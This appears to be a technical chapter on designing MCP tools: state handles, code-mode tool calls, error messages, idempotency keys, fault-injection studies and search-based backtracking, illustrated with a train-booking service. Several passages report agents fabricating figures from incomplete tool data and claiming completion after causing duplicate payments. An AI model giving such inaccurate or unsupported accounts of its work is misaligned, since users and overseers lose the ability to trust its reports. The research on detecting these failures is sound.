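Recovery depends heavily on whether the error produces a message. *ASIWorld* (2026) placed agents in a survival game. Most eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as a rejected building site, but they often missed preparations and small details when no error prompted them. In the train service, an expired hold produces an error message as soon as the model calls `pay`, but payment for a seat on the wrong train goes through without one.

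The 60% figure is therefore a useful baseline, but it doesn't predict actual results well. A developer can improve on it by making each step more reliable or errors easier to see.

### From sessions to handles

Until MCP removed sessions in July 2026, a server could use them to keep state that the model never saw. The server issued a session identifier, which the client returned with each request in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header, and the server could store a shopping cart or an open browser under that identifier. In a train service built this way, `hold_seat` could store the hold in the session, so `pay` would need no arguments.

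*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) is the proposal that removed sessions from MCP. Alexander argues that server developers could not rely on sessions because the standard never defined how long one lasts. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, so a shopping cart stored in the session was lost before the next call. Many desktop programs kept one session for as long as they ran, so separate conversations shared a cart. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that sharing a session could also let instructions from one conversation influence another.

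A session also gives everything in it the same scope. Alexander imagines an agent that sends several helper agents to shop for one order. The helpers should share a cart, but each needs its own browser. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsing, but separate sessions give each helper a separate cart.

The revision solves this with handles. A `create_basket` tool returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes it as `basket_id` whenever it calls `add_item` or `checkout`. The main agent can create one basket, give its identifier to every helper, and let each helper open a separate browser with its own identifier. `hold_seat` already follows this pattern, as do widely used servers such as GitHub's, where the number of a proposed code change is the handle.

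The Model Context Protocol treats a handle as an ordinary string in one result and an ordinary argument in a later call. Nothing marks it as a handle for the client, and the model has to infer from names and descriptions that the string and the argument are connected.

The revision also stops a server from changing its list of tools as a side effect of a call. Previously, a database server could wait to list its `query` tool until the model had called `connect_database`. Now it has to list `query` from the start, and can require a `connection_id` that `connect_database` returns. The model sees a tool it can't use yet, but it can learn from the schema that it needs a `connection_id` first.

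The change has little effect on most servers. Alexander reports that, of 1,000 open-source MCP servers classified by a language model, 90% did not use the session identifier in their own code and only 2.5% stored application state under it.

### Whether the model should carry the identifier

The maintainers argue that because the model can see a handle, it can keep two baskets apart, or return to one the next day using the identifier in the saved conversation. Madabhushi adds that handles also help the person asked to approve a call, who can't tell which basket `checkout` will buy if it takes no arguments. This may be the strongest argument for handles, because it doesn't depend on how well the model reasons.

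The objection is that the model can make mistakes in work that software used to do. Alexander considers that the model may miscopy an identifier, or that the client may drop it during compaction, when it summarises the earlier part of a long conversation. He replies that current models already carry file paths and other identifiers reliably, and that compaction would also make a model forget what was in a session's cart.

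He gives no measurements for the first reply, and the second is only partly convincing. A model that lost track of what was in a session's cart could call `view_cart` without arguments while the session lasted, but a model that has lost a handle can't specify which cart to view. The guidance therefore mentions an optional tool that lists what the model has created.

A valid handle for the wrong object is more dangerous than a misspelt one, which usually just fails. If a user has three open carts, the model could pay for the wrong one. Madabhushi suggests giving carts readable names, such as "Birthday gifts", and repeating the name and the number of items after every change. The model or the user might then notice the mistake before checkout.

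Handles also end up in chat logs and in other agents' prompts, where other people may find them. Alexander recommends that, on every call, the server check that the user has permission to use the object. A server without logins can't do this, so it should use long random identifiers that expire.

### Why the description should state how long a handle lasts

A handle can outlast the connection, the conversation and the program that created it, so the conversation doesn't show when the handle will expire. The Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that servers state the lifetime in the description of the tool that creates the handle, for example that baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity. The model can then take the limit into account before it calls the tool. If the limit appears only in the server's documentation for developers, the model won't see it.

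The description of `hold_seat` already mentions the 15-minute limit. A model that reads this could ask the user to approve the price before holding the seat, or warn the user that the offer is short-lived. But it can't tell that a hold has expired unless it also knows when the hold began and what time it is now. The tool could return an expiry time with the `hold_id`, and the client could add the current time to each message. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that even this may not be enough, so the server still has to reject an expired hold with a clear error.

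### Calling tools through code

With ordinary calls, every result enters the context, even if the model needs only one number from it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, proposes letting the model write a program that calls the tools. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, calls its version Code Mode. It usually works like this:

1. The client gives the model the tools as functions in a programming language, or a way to search for them.
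2. The model writes a program that calls several tools and processes their results.
3. The client runs the program in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to other systems.
4. Only the program's printed output enters the context.

For the train booking, the model could write:

```python
trains = search_trains({"from": "Lyon", "to": "Turin", "date": "2027-03-12"})
early = [t for t in trains if t["arrival"] < "12:00"]
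best = min(early, key=lambda t: t["price"])
hold = hold_seat({"train_id": best["train_id"]})
print(best["train_id"], best["price"], hold["hold_id"])
```

Only `T517 35 H7302` enters the context. With three trains this barely shortens the context, but with 3,000 it would shorten it a lot. The program also copies the `train_id` exactly, so the model can't mistype it.

When a model writes a program that calls tools, it must know the format of each result before it has seen one. According to its description, `search_trains` returns an arrival time, but the description doesn't specify whether the field is named `arrival` or `arrival_time`, or whether the trains come as a plain list. With an ordinary call, the model could read the result before using it.

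Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, measured how much this matters. Three open-weight models attempted 119 tasks with 42 simulated tools for jobs such as billing and customer records. They used either ordinary calls or code, and the code versions came with or without a handwritten note on the form of each result:

| Model | Success, ordinary calls | Success, code without notes | Success, code with notes | Tokens per task, ordinary calls | Tokens per task, code with notes |
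|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Without the notes, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with ordinary calls. With the notes, all three models did better with code, though Gemma's gain was small enough to be due to chance. An output schema could supply the same information, but Rai didn't test how much real schemas would help.

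Some of the token savings came from tool search, because the models using code looked up tools while those using ordinary calls were given all 42. In another comparison, a small model selected the tools in both cases, which removed this difference. Code then raised Qwen's success rate from 82.4% to 98.3% and cut its tokens from 15,099 to 5,703, and the other two models also improved. But the tasks came from only 21 templates, and when Rai allowed for this, the overall benefit in that comparison remained statistically significant only for Qwen.

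Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Eleven did at least as well when writing code to call tools as when making ordinary calls, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% to 82.8%. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with code, mainly because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and their programs crashed. These failures brought the average for code down to 77.0%, slightly below the 78.6% for ordinary calls.

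Code helped most when a task needed many separate calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote complete sets of up to 70 ordinary calls, but never a complete set of 100. When it wrote a program with a loop, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 either way. Code used fewer tokens only above about 26 calls, because the instructions for writing it added tokens to the prompt.

The study provides much less evidence about carrying information between calls, because its tools returned only the arguments they received. In one task, the model had to find a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square. Since the first tool returned no circumference, the model's program calculated it with its own formula. A real `hold_id` can't be calculated, so success on these tasks doesn't show that a model would use one correctly.

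Studies fairly consistently find that code saves tokens, but they differ on whether it saves time. Code was faster for 13 of the 14 models Patel and colleagues tested on chained tasks. AIMultiple's *Code execution with MCP* reports 78.5% fewer input tokens but 120% more output tokens and a 7% longer wait. The AIMultiple test used GPT-4.1 with 63 browser tools, and both methods succeeded every time, so it can't show a difference in accuracy.

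Which method works better also depends on the structure of the task. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on ten MCP servers. Code saved the most on fixed sequences and on tasks where one result led to many independent calls. Ordinary calls suited tasks where the model had to judge each result before choosing the next step, such as deciding which articles were relevant. With ordinary calls, the model can change course after any result, but if it has written a program based on a wrong assumption, it has to write a new program. Felendler and colleagues also found that using code creates more openings for attack, since text from a malicious tool can influence the code that the model writes next.

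Keeping intermediate results out of the context also hides mistakes, because a model that sees only the final result has little reason to doubt it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a digest that gave the total number of mentions as 122 instead of about 4,640 because it had used a capped count.

Code can remove the main advantage of handles if it doesn't return them to the model. If the train program printed the price but not the `hold_id`, the seat would be held, but the model would have no way to pay for it or release it. A program should print every handle the model may need later, along with its expiry time. It should also stop before any step that needs a decision. One program can search, filter and hold the seat, but `pay` should remain a separate call that the model makes after the user has seen the price.

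## How errors reach the model and when it can correct them

Once the user has approved the price, the model calls `pay`, and the call may fail. If the hold has expired, the model needs a new one. If the server is overloaded, the same call may work a minute later. If the charge went through but the reply was lost, repeating the call may charge the user twice. The model has to infer the cause from the result it receives, and sometimes that result contains no sign of a failure.

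### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Example | Evidence in the context | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected input | `search_trains` with a date in 2025 | An error message, which may name the faulty input | Correct the input and call again |
| Refusal by a business rule | `pay` for an expired hold | An error message about a rule, although the call was well formed | Meet the condition first, for example with a new hold, or tell the user |
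| Outage or timeout | The server is down, or no reply arrives | An error message that finds no fault with the call | Wait and repeat the call, but first check whether it has already changed something |
| Silent error | `search_trains` returns only half of the trains | A result that looks normal | Compare the result with the request and earlier results, or check it with another call |

Error messages don't always show which kind of failure has occurred. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) sort errors by whether the model should repeat the call, change it, or stop. They don't assign an action to some errors, such as a missing file, because the right response depends on the task.

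Silent errors leave the least evidence. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured one type in real public APIs, where a server ignores a parameter and answers as if it had applied it. Suppose the model asks the train service for trains under €40, and the server ignores the limit. The model can notice the mistake if the result includes prices, but not if it contains only the number of matching trains. An empty result is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that no trains run that day or that the server didn't recognise a station name.

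### The same date sent three times

Even a clear error message can't help a model that never receives it. MCP reports a failed call in one of two ways. A tool execution error is an ordinary result marked `isError: true`, and clients should pass it to the model. A protocol error is a reply to the client itself with a numeric code, and the client may withhold it from the model.

SEP-1303, a proposal to change the Model Context Protocol standard, describes a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates. The tool's input schema could specify the format of a date but not that the date must be later than today. When a user gave only a day and a month, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, typically sent a date in 2024. The server rejected the date with a protocol error. The reason never reached the model, and Cursor sent the same request three times.

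The standard was partly to blame because it listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool execution errors, although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. The proposal, which the maintainers accepted, classifies every rejected argument as a tool execution error. It predicts that models will complete more tasks as a result, but gives no measurements.

The current Model Context Protocol standard still classifies malformed requests, server errors and calls to unknown tools as protocol errors, which it describes as less likely to be fixed by models. That seems doubtful for unknown tools, since a model that called `find_trains` by mistake could easily switch to `search_trains` if it saw the error message. Woo and colleagues' own software treats this error as one that the model can fix.

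### What a useful error message contains

Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for server developers, gives the example of a server that stores a single note, `welcome`. If the model tries to read a note called `drafts`, the server replies `No note with id "drafts". Known ids: welcome`. The model can then call the tool again with an identifier that exists. If the model tries to delete `drafts`, the server replies `Cannot delete "drafts": no such note`, which identifies the problem but doesn't suggest a fix.

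For an expired hold, the train service could return any of these messages:

| Message | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| `Error 409` | The call failed |
| `Hold H7302 has expired` | The fault, but not the remedy or whether the card was charged |
| `Hold H7302 expired at 14:15. Card not charged. Call hold_seat with T517 to get a new hold.` | The fault, the state of the payment and the next call |

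The last message is the only one that rules out a charge. Few servers seem to provide this information in a form that ordinary software can use. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, deliberately caused 21 failures on ten MCP servers and examined the structured fields of the results. In 18 cases the fields showed that the call had failed, and in eight they suggested a general type of response. They never identified the specific cause, gave a repair, or indicated whether the call was safe to repeat. The message text often contained more, so a model may be able to respond where a simple program can't. The sample is small, however.

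More detailed error feedback helps in some cases but not in others. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment by Ray and Goyal in which a list of permitted alternatives raised one model's successful repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50. They also cite a study of database queries in which the database's own error messages worked about as well as more elaborate feedback, perhaps because a database error usually names the fault already.

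Woo and colleagues tested whether the position of an error message matters. They gave open models errors from simple, read-only tools and recorded the next action. When the error appeared in the tool's result, as it usually does, five of six models rarely repeated a call after a temporary failure (0% to 37% of the time), although repeating it was the right response. When the researchers removed the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's message, the same five models almost always acted correctly.

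This arrangement had a serious side effect on Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B kept making calls after errors that no call could fix, and didn't stop in any of 60 cases even when the note included "Do not call any tool again." When the note came in a new message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases. Keeping the failed call and adding a new message was therefore the safest arrangement, though for most models it was no better than removing the call.

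The notes in these later tests also included a sentence of advice, such as "This cannot be fixed by retrying or by changing the arguments," so the results partly measure how well models follow advice, not only how well they diagnose errors. Woo and colleagues wrote software that chose the advice based on the wording of the error, and tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with faulty tools. The software raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but it gave the correct advice for only 29.8% of the errors. A version that was given the type of every error did a further 17 to 19 points better. The server often has information about why a call failed, so its developer can write this advice better than anyone who has to guess from the error text.

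### When a payment times out

After some failures, even the client cannot determine what happened. Suppose the model calls `pay` for H7302 at 14:05. The server charges the card €35, but the network loses the reply, and the client reports a timeout after 30 seconds. The model would receive the same timeout if the request had never reached the server, or if the server were still processing it.

Assume that the service charges the card every time it receives a valid `pay` call. This table shows the total charge for each response:

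| What the model does | Request never arrived | Charge complete, reply lost | Request delayed, charge at 14:07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | €0, no ticket | €35 | €35 |
| Repeats `pay` at once | €35 | €70 | €70 |
| Checks at 14:06, then repeats `pay` if it finds no charge | €35 | €35 | €70 |
| Repeats `pay` with the same idempotency key | €35 | €35 | €35 |

Repeating the call without checking works only if the request never arrived. Giving up avoids a second charge, but the user may have paid for a ticket without knowing it. A status check shows whether the request or the reply was lost, but the train service would need a new tool for this, such as `get_payment`. A check made too early misses a charge that has not yet gone through.

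An idempotency key solves the problem in all three cases. It is a unique value that the model or client attaches to the first call and uses again for every repeat. The server stores the key with the outcome of the call. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored outcome instead of charging the card. This makes the call idempotent, so a repeat has no further effect. The `pay` tool could accept a key through an input like this:

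```json
"idempotency_key": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "A unique value for this purchase. Use the same value again if you repeat the call after a timeout."
}
```

The train service could also use the `hold_id` as the key, allowing only one payment per hold and returning the existing ticket if the model repeats the call. The description should state this, because otherwise the model has no indication that repeating the call is safe.

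Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that status checks alone can't always prevent a double payment. If a request never arrived, any strategy that is certain to complete the purchase must eventually send it again. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. If the delay is long enough, the strategy will therefore resend that request too, and the customer will pay twice once the original takes effect. Waiting before the check works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

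Li tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. He compared each run with a complete record of what the services had done, so a duplicate counted even if the agent later refunded it. The table shows how often four of the models caused one:

| Model | A check would show the effect | Request still in progress | Network delivers the request twice |
|---|---|---|---|
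| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

The strongest models usually checked before repeating a call, which prevented duplicates when the first call's effect was already visible, but not when the request was still in progress. When the network delivered a request twice, the model received no error, so only a key sent with the first call could prevent the duplicate.

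At first, only a few of the services' operations accepted keys. Li then added key support to the others that needed it and reran four of the models. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for requests still in progress, and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. The models attached keys in 98% of runs without special instruction. The remaining duplicates arose when the first call had no key or the model created a new key for the repeat, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one. In 432 cases where the model repeated a delayed request with its original key, there were no duplicates.

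These figures probably understate the problem in ordinary use, because every task included an instruction to perform each action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in the cases that a check could have resolved. The agent's final report is also a poor safeguard, because in 90% of the runs with duplicates, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Clients can also cause duplicates, because many repeat failed requests automatically before the model sees any error. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A client should repeat a call automatically only if it has good reason to believe that the call is idempotent. MCP's `idempotentHint` can provide that reason, but only if the client trusts the server.

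### Experiments with injected errors

Researchers study recovery by deliberately making tools fail to compare how agents respond to the same fault. In *CRITICTOOL*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) first examined errors in four existing benchmarks. GPT-4o recovered from between 17% and 54% of the errors, depending on the benchmark.

They then built their own test, CriticTool, from 2,740 examples. Each example contains the beginning of a trajectory, often with an error in the last step, and the model has to continue it. Some errors are typical of models, such as choosing the wrong tool, inventing a tool, or supplying the wrong inputs. Others come from outside the model, such as a lost connection.

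GPT-4o had the highest overall score of the 14 models. It corrected a model's mistakes well, scoring 86 out of 100 for choosing the right tool and 80 for the right arguments. After an outside error, it scored only 21 for retrying the failed call but 92 for not retrying it endlessly, while Claude 3.5 scored 38 and 56. Huang and colleagues note that wrong tool choices were particularly hard to detect, because a wrong tool with valid arguments often produces no error message.

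Three studies from 2026 used newer models and let the agents continue to the end of the task:

| Study | Tasks | Models | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze | 400 | 9, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Visible or silent, temporary or permanent |
| Loud/Quiet | 24 | 6, including Claude Haiku 4.5 | Timeout, missing tool, renamed input, altered value |
| RetryRealistic | 30 | 4, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 | Nine types, using real files and databases |

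Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, created ToolMaze to separate faults by whether they were visible and whether they lasted. An agent could recover by repeating the call, by finding another path, or by stopping if no path existed. These are the average recovery rates when the prompt warned the agents that tools might fail:

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 81% | 38% |
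| Silent error | 28% | 18% |

An agent can recover from a temporary fault by repeating the call, but it must first notice a silent fault before it can correct it. Permanent faults were difficult even when they were visible, because the agent had to revise its plan or recognise that no solution remained.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured separately whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. A language model judged from each agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. An agent counted as recovered if it left the simulated system in the same state as one of its own fault-free runs.

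| Fault | Noticed | Recovered | Same tool at least three times in a row | Identical call at least three times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.1% |
| Renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Altered value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.8% |

Two runs without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, which is the baseline for the recovery rates. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate below that baseline. The 60.4% for altered values can overstate recovery, because the measure covers only the state of the system. An agent that read a wrong balance and reported it to the user would still count as having recovered.

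*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) checked the final answers instead. In one task, an agent had to total the revenue in a file, but the tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported 32,000 as the total for all rows, when the correct figure was 48,750. Incomplete data like this led to a false or unsupported answer in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission. In 78.1% of the runs where permission was denied, the agent admitted failure or gave no result.

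Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. But the type of fault accounted for only 6.1% of the variation in false answers, and the model for only 3.8%. In all four models, incomplete data produced more false answers than any other fault, which is the more useful finding.

### Why agents repeat failed calls

In Kraishan's experiment, agents rarely repeated an identical call, and most that returned to the same tool changed the arguments. Older or smaller models are more likely to get stuck. Huang and colleagues found that models tended to repeat the same call more than three times when they failed to recognise an outside error.

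A model can become more likely to repeat a failed call when that call stays in its context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the context included the failed call and its error message, the average probability of repeating the call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a success message or a neutral reply. He attributes 83% of the effect to the call's text, which the models tended to copy, and little of it to the error message.

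This seems to conflict with Woo and colleagues' finding that models repeated calls too rarely, but their models were larger and the figures were for temporary failures, where repeating the call was correct. The number of repeated calls is therefore a poor measure of error recovery unless researchers also consider why each call failed.

### The dispute over self-correction

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can improve its work by reviewing it. *Reflexion* and *Self-Refine*, two methods from 2023, have a model criticise its earlier attempts and try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) argued that the models of the time couldn't improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback. A model may repeat a mistake when it reviews its answer, or change a correct answer to a wrong one.

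But the same paper accepts that outside feedback helps. It cites experiments in which models wrote better code when given the results of running it, and checked their answers more effectively with search engines and calculators. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a later survey, also describes self-correction without feedback as difficult, especially for small models, and lists several methods that use the results of running code to guide corrections.

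Much of the dispute therefore comes from using "self-correction" for two different tasks. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) separates them by the information the model receives. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has only its answer and its own criticism of that answer. In other experiments, it also receives the output of a program, a document, or even the correct answer. The survey classes *Reflexion* with the experiments that rely on information, such as correct answers, that an agent wouldn't have in ordinary use.

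Tool use often supplies the outside information that intrinsic self-correction lacks. If `search_trains` rejects a past date and returns today's date, the response gives the model new information, as does a status check after a timeout. Evidence that models can't correct their reasoning unaided therefore doesn't show that they can't recover from tool errors.

A silent error is closer to intrinsic self-correction, because no message draws attention to it. Even so, the context may contain evidence that the model has overlooked, such as a negative number of items in stock. In that case, a prompt to look more carefully could help. The results of such prompts are mixed:

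- Li asked models to reflect after each error. None of the four models he tested caused fewer duplicates as a result.
- Kraishan asked two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. They noticed no more of the altered values than before.
- Zhu and colleagues warned agents that tools might fail and described ways to recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on tasks with temporary silent errors rose from 6.75% to 43.25%.

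General requests to reflect may be less useful than specific advice. Li's results fit this explanation. Five sentences of advice on reliability reduced duplicates from 40% to 32% for the weakest of the four models, though they made little difference to the strongest. But the studies used different tasks and models, so comparing them can't settle the question. Zhu and colleagues also used the warning only in tasks with a fault, so their study doesn't show how often it would make an agent distrust a correct result.

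Separate software can also check the agent's work. Kaynar and colleagues added a program that tested whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tools' results, and recalculated totals from the data the agent had received. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also watched for errors and gave advice. Together, the program and the model raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced the share of false ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. But if a tool returns only half of the rows, the recalculated total will match the agent's wrong answer.

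### What recent models change

Models have most clearly improved at using available feedback. In Li's tests, GPT-4.1 often caused duplicates that a status check would have prevented, while GPT-6 Astra caused none. Models did less well with silent errors, although those tests used older models than GPT-6. Without a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of ToolMaze tasks when the tools worked, 49% when there was a temporary visible error, and 5.75% when the temporary error was silent. With the warning, it completed 27.75% of tasks with a temporary silent error.

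Larger models aren't necessarily much better at recovery. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 4.88 points in recovery. Six models from different developers are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in training.

The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Kaynar and colleagues found that false answers became 8.3 percentage points more common when agents couldn't write out their reasoning. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with versions that answered more directly. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about as often. Kraishan could judge only what the agents wrote, so a fault that a reasoning model noticed but didn't mention would count as missed.

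Better models can use more of the evidence in a tool's output, but not evidence that the output omits. Developers can make some silent errors visible by having the tool return more information. If `search_trains` returned the route, the date and the total number of matching trains along with the list, a model that received six trains out of twelve would at least have a reason to call the tool again.

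## Backtracking by searching over sequences of calls

Sometimes every call succeeds and the agent still can't finish, because an earlier choice has led to a dead end. Correcting the latest call won't help. The agent has to backtrack, which means returning to an earlier decision point and trying a different call there. Backtracking is easy to confuse with retrying and with rollback:

| Response | What happens | Example |
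|---|---|---|
| Retry | The agent makes the same call again | It repeats `search_trains` after a timeout |
| Backtracking | The agent returns to an earlier decision and makes a different call | It drops a route through Geneva and looks for one through Chambéry |
| Rollback | Software restores the world state, or part of it | The train service returns to its condition before a payment |

A program can make a model backtrack by cutting the end off the conversation and asking the model to continue from what remains. This changes only the context, so it doesn't undo the effects of the removed calls, such as a seat reservation or a payment.

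A ReAct agent follows a single trajectory. It can change its plan, but its failed calls stay in the context, and nothing makes it reconsider an earlier choice. In 2023, several groups ran the model inside a search program that kept multiple partial trajectories and chose which one to continue.

### Depth-first search in ToolLLM

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, needed successful trajectories to train a model on ToolBench, their collection of web APIs. Even GPT-4 often failed to produce one with ReAct, because a wrong call could trap the model in a loop and ReAct explored only one direction. The researchers therefore developed a depth-first search-based decision tree (DFSDT).

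Each node of the tree is a partial trajectory, made up of the request and the calls and results so far. At each node the model can propose a call, give an answer, or give up. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
search(path):
    tried = []
    while the budget allows another attempt from this point:
        step = model(path, tried)
        if step is an answer:    return step
        if step is "give up":    return failure
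        result = run(step)
        outcome = search(path + step + result)
        if outcome is an answer: return outcome
        add step to tried
    return failure
```

Without the `tried` list, the model would see the same context each time the search returned to a node, and might well propose the same call again. The software therefore shows the model the earlier calls from that node and instructs it to choose a different one.

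Suppose that all direct trains from Lyon to Turin are full on 12 March, and the user wants to know whether any route with one change arrives before noon. The search could go like this:

| Step | Where the model continues from | What the model writes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request | Search Lyon to Turin | No trains |
| 2 | Step 1 | Search Lyon to Geneva | Arrives 08:30, €25 |
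| 3 | Step 2 | Search Geneva to Turin | Earliest arrival 14:10 |
| 4 | Step 3 | Give up | The software returns to the end of step 2 |
| 5 | Step 2, with the search from Geneva listed as tried | Give up | The software returns to the end of step 1 |
| 6 | Step 1, with the search to Geneva listed as tried | Search Lyon to Chambéry | Arrives 08:05, €19 |
| 7 | Step 6 | Search Chambéry to Turin | Leaves 08:30, arrives 11:15, €24 |
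| 8 | Step 7 | Answer: through Chambéry, €43 | The search ends |

At step 6 the model keeps the useful result of step 1, but no longer sees the timetable from Geneva.

Qin and colleagues chose depth-first search because they needed only one valid path for each request. Breadth-first search, which tries all the options at one level before going deeper, would have made many calls on paths they didn't need. They also left out the classical method's step of having the model propose several calls at each node and then rank them, because ranking *n* options takes roughly *n* log *n* comparisons and the option the model proposed first usually came out on top anyway. DFSDT therefore takes no more computation than ReAct if the model never gives up.

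### The comparison with ReAct

A search makes more calls than a single ReAct run, so it might do better simply because it has more chances. To test this, Qin and colleagues also ran ReAct repeatedly until it had cost as much as DFSDT, and counted a request as passed if any of the runs succeeded. The model in this test was ChatGPT:

| Requests passed | ReAct, one run | ReAct, equal spending | DFSDT |
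|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 37.8% | 49.4% | 58.0% |
| Several tools from one category | 40.6% | 49.4% | 70.6% |
| Several tools from one collection | 27.6% | 34.6% | 62.8% |
| Average | 35.3% | 44.5% | 63.8% |

Extra calls alone account for about a third of the average gain. The rest came from how DFSDT used its calls, and this part was largest on the hardest requests. The control doesn't show which feature of DFSDT was responsible. The search kept the useful beginnings of failed trajectories and also gave the model information about its earlier attempts, and either could have helped.

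Qin and colleagues go further and say that DFSDT solves requests that ReAct can't, no matter how many times it runs. Their control experiment doesn't establish this, because they stopped rerunning ReAct once it had used as many resources as DFSDT. ChatGPT also judged the results, and it could pass a run that gave up after trying every tool without success. This rule may favour a method that tries more tools.

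The main experiment included other models and a slightly different mix of requests:

| Model | ReAct | DFSDT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 6.8% | 22.6% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5% | 43.1% |
| ChatGPT | 40.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0% | 66.7% |

Qin and colleagues trained ToolLLaMA, a small model, on the trajectories their search had found. ChatGPT with DFSDT passed more requests than GPT-4 with ReAct, so in 2023 a search program could make up for a weaker model. All five models are now long out of date, so these figures are only of historical interest.

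### Estimating which branch is best

DFSDT continues with a branch until the model gives up, even if another branch looks better. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, added an estimate of each branch's value. Their method, LATS, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which had helped computers to play Go. It repeats these steps:

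1. Starting from the request, the software follows the highest-scoring branch to a node that it hasn't yet explored further.
2. The model proposes several calls from there, usually five, and the software runs them.
3. The model rates the progress after each result. The software combines this rating with how often the model proposed the same call, on the theory that a popular choice is more likely to be right.
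4. The software continues from the best of these nodes until the trajectory ends.
5. It uses the outcome to update the value of every node along the path.
6. If the trajectory failed, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the software includes this note in later attempts.

The score in step 1 is `V + w × √(ln P / N)`. V is the branch's estimated value, N is the number of times the search has visited the branch, P is the number of visits to the node the branch starts from, and w sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose the search has visited the Geneva branch eight times and the Chambéry branch once, with values of 0.6 and 0.5. If w = 1 and P = 9, Geneva scores 1.12 and Chambéry 1.98. The search goes to Chambéry next because it has visited that branch only once.

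Using GPT-3.5, LATS correctly answered 63% of 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. ReAct correctly answered 32% with one attempt and 42% with 250, about as many samples as LATS could draw. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, LATS bought a fully suitable product for 38% of 50 requests, compared with 28% for ReAct and 32% for the best of 30 ReAct attempts. In the HotPotQA test, every method received feedback on whether its answer was correct. The test therefore measures how well LATS searches with a signal that an agent working for a real user rarely gets.

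*ToolChain* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses A* search, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest `g + h`, where g is the cost of the plan so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. A call adds little to g if it fits earlier successful plans and the model often proposes it. The software estimates h from where similar calls came in earlier plans and from the remaining steps, which it has the model generate. Zhuang and colleagues didn't ask the model to estimate h directly because such estimates are often overconfident.

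They tested the method on four sets of tasks from a different collection that is also called ToolBench:

| Method | Average, GPT-3.5 | Average, GPT-4 | Trip booking, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 59.3% | 69.6% | 86.7% |
| Depth-first search | 59.5% | 69.9% | 81.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 64.8% | 72.1% | 86.7% |
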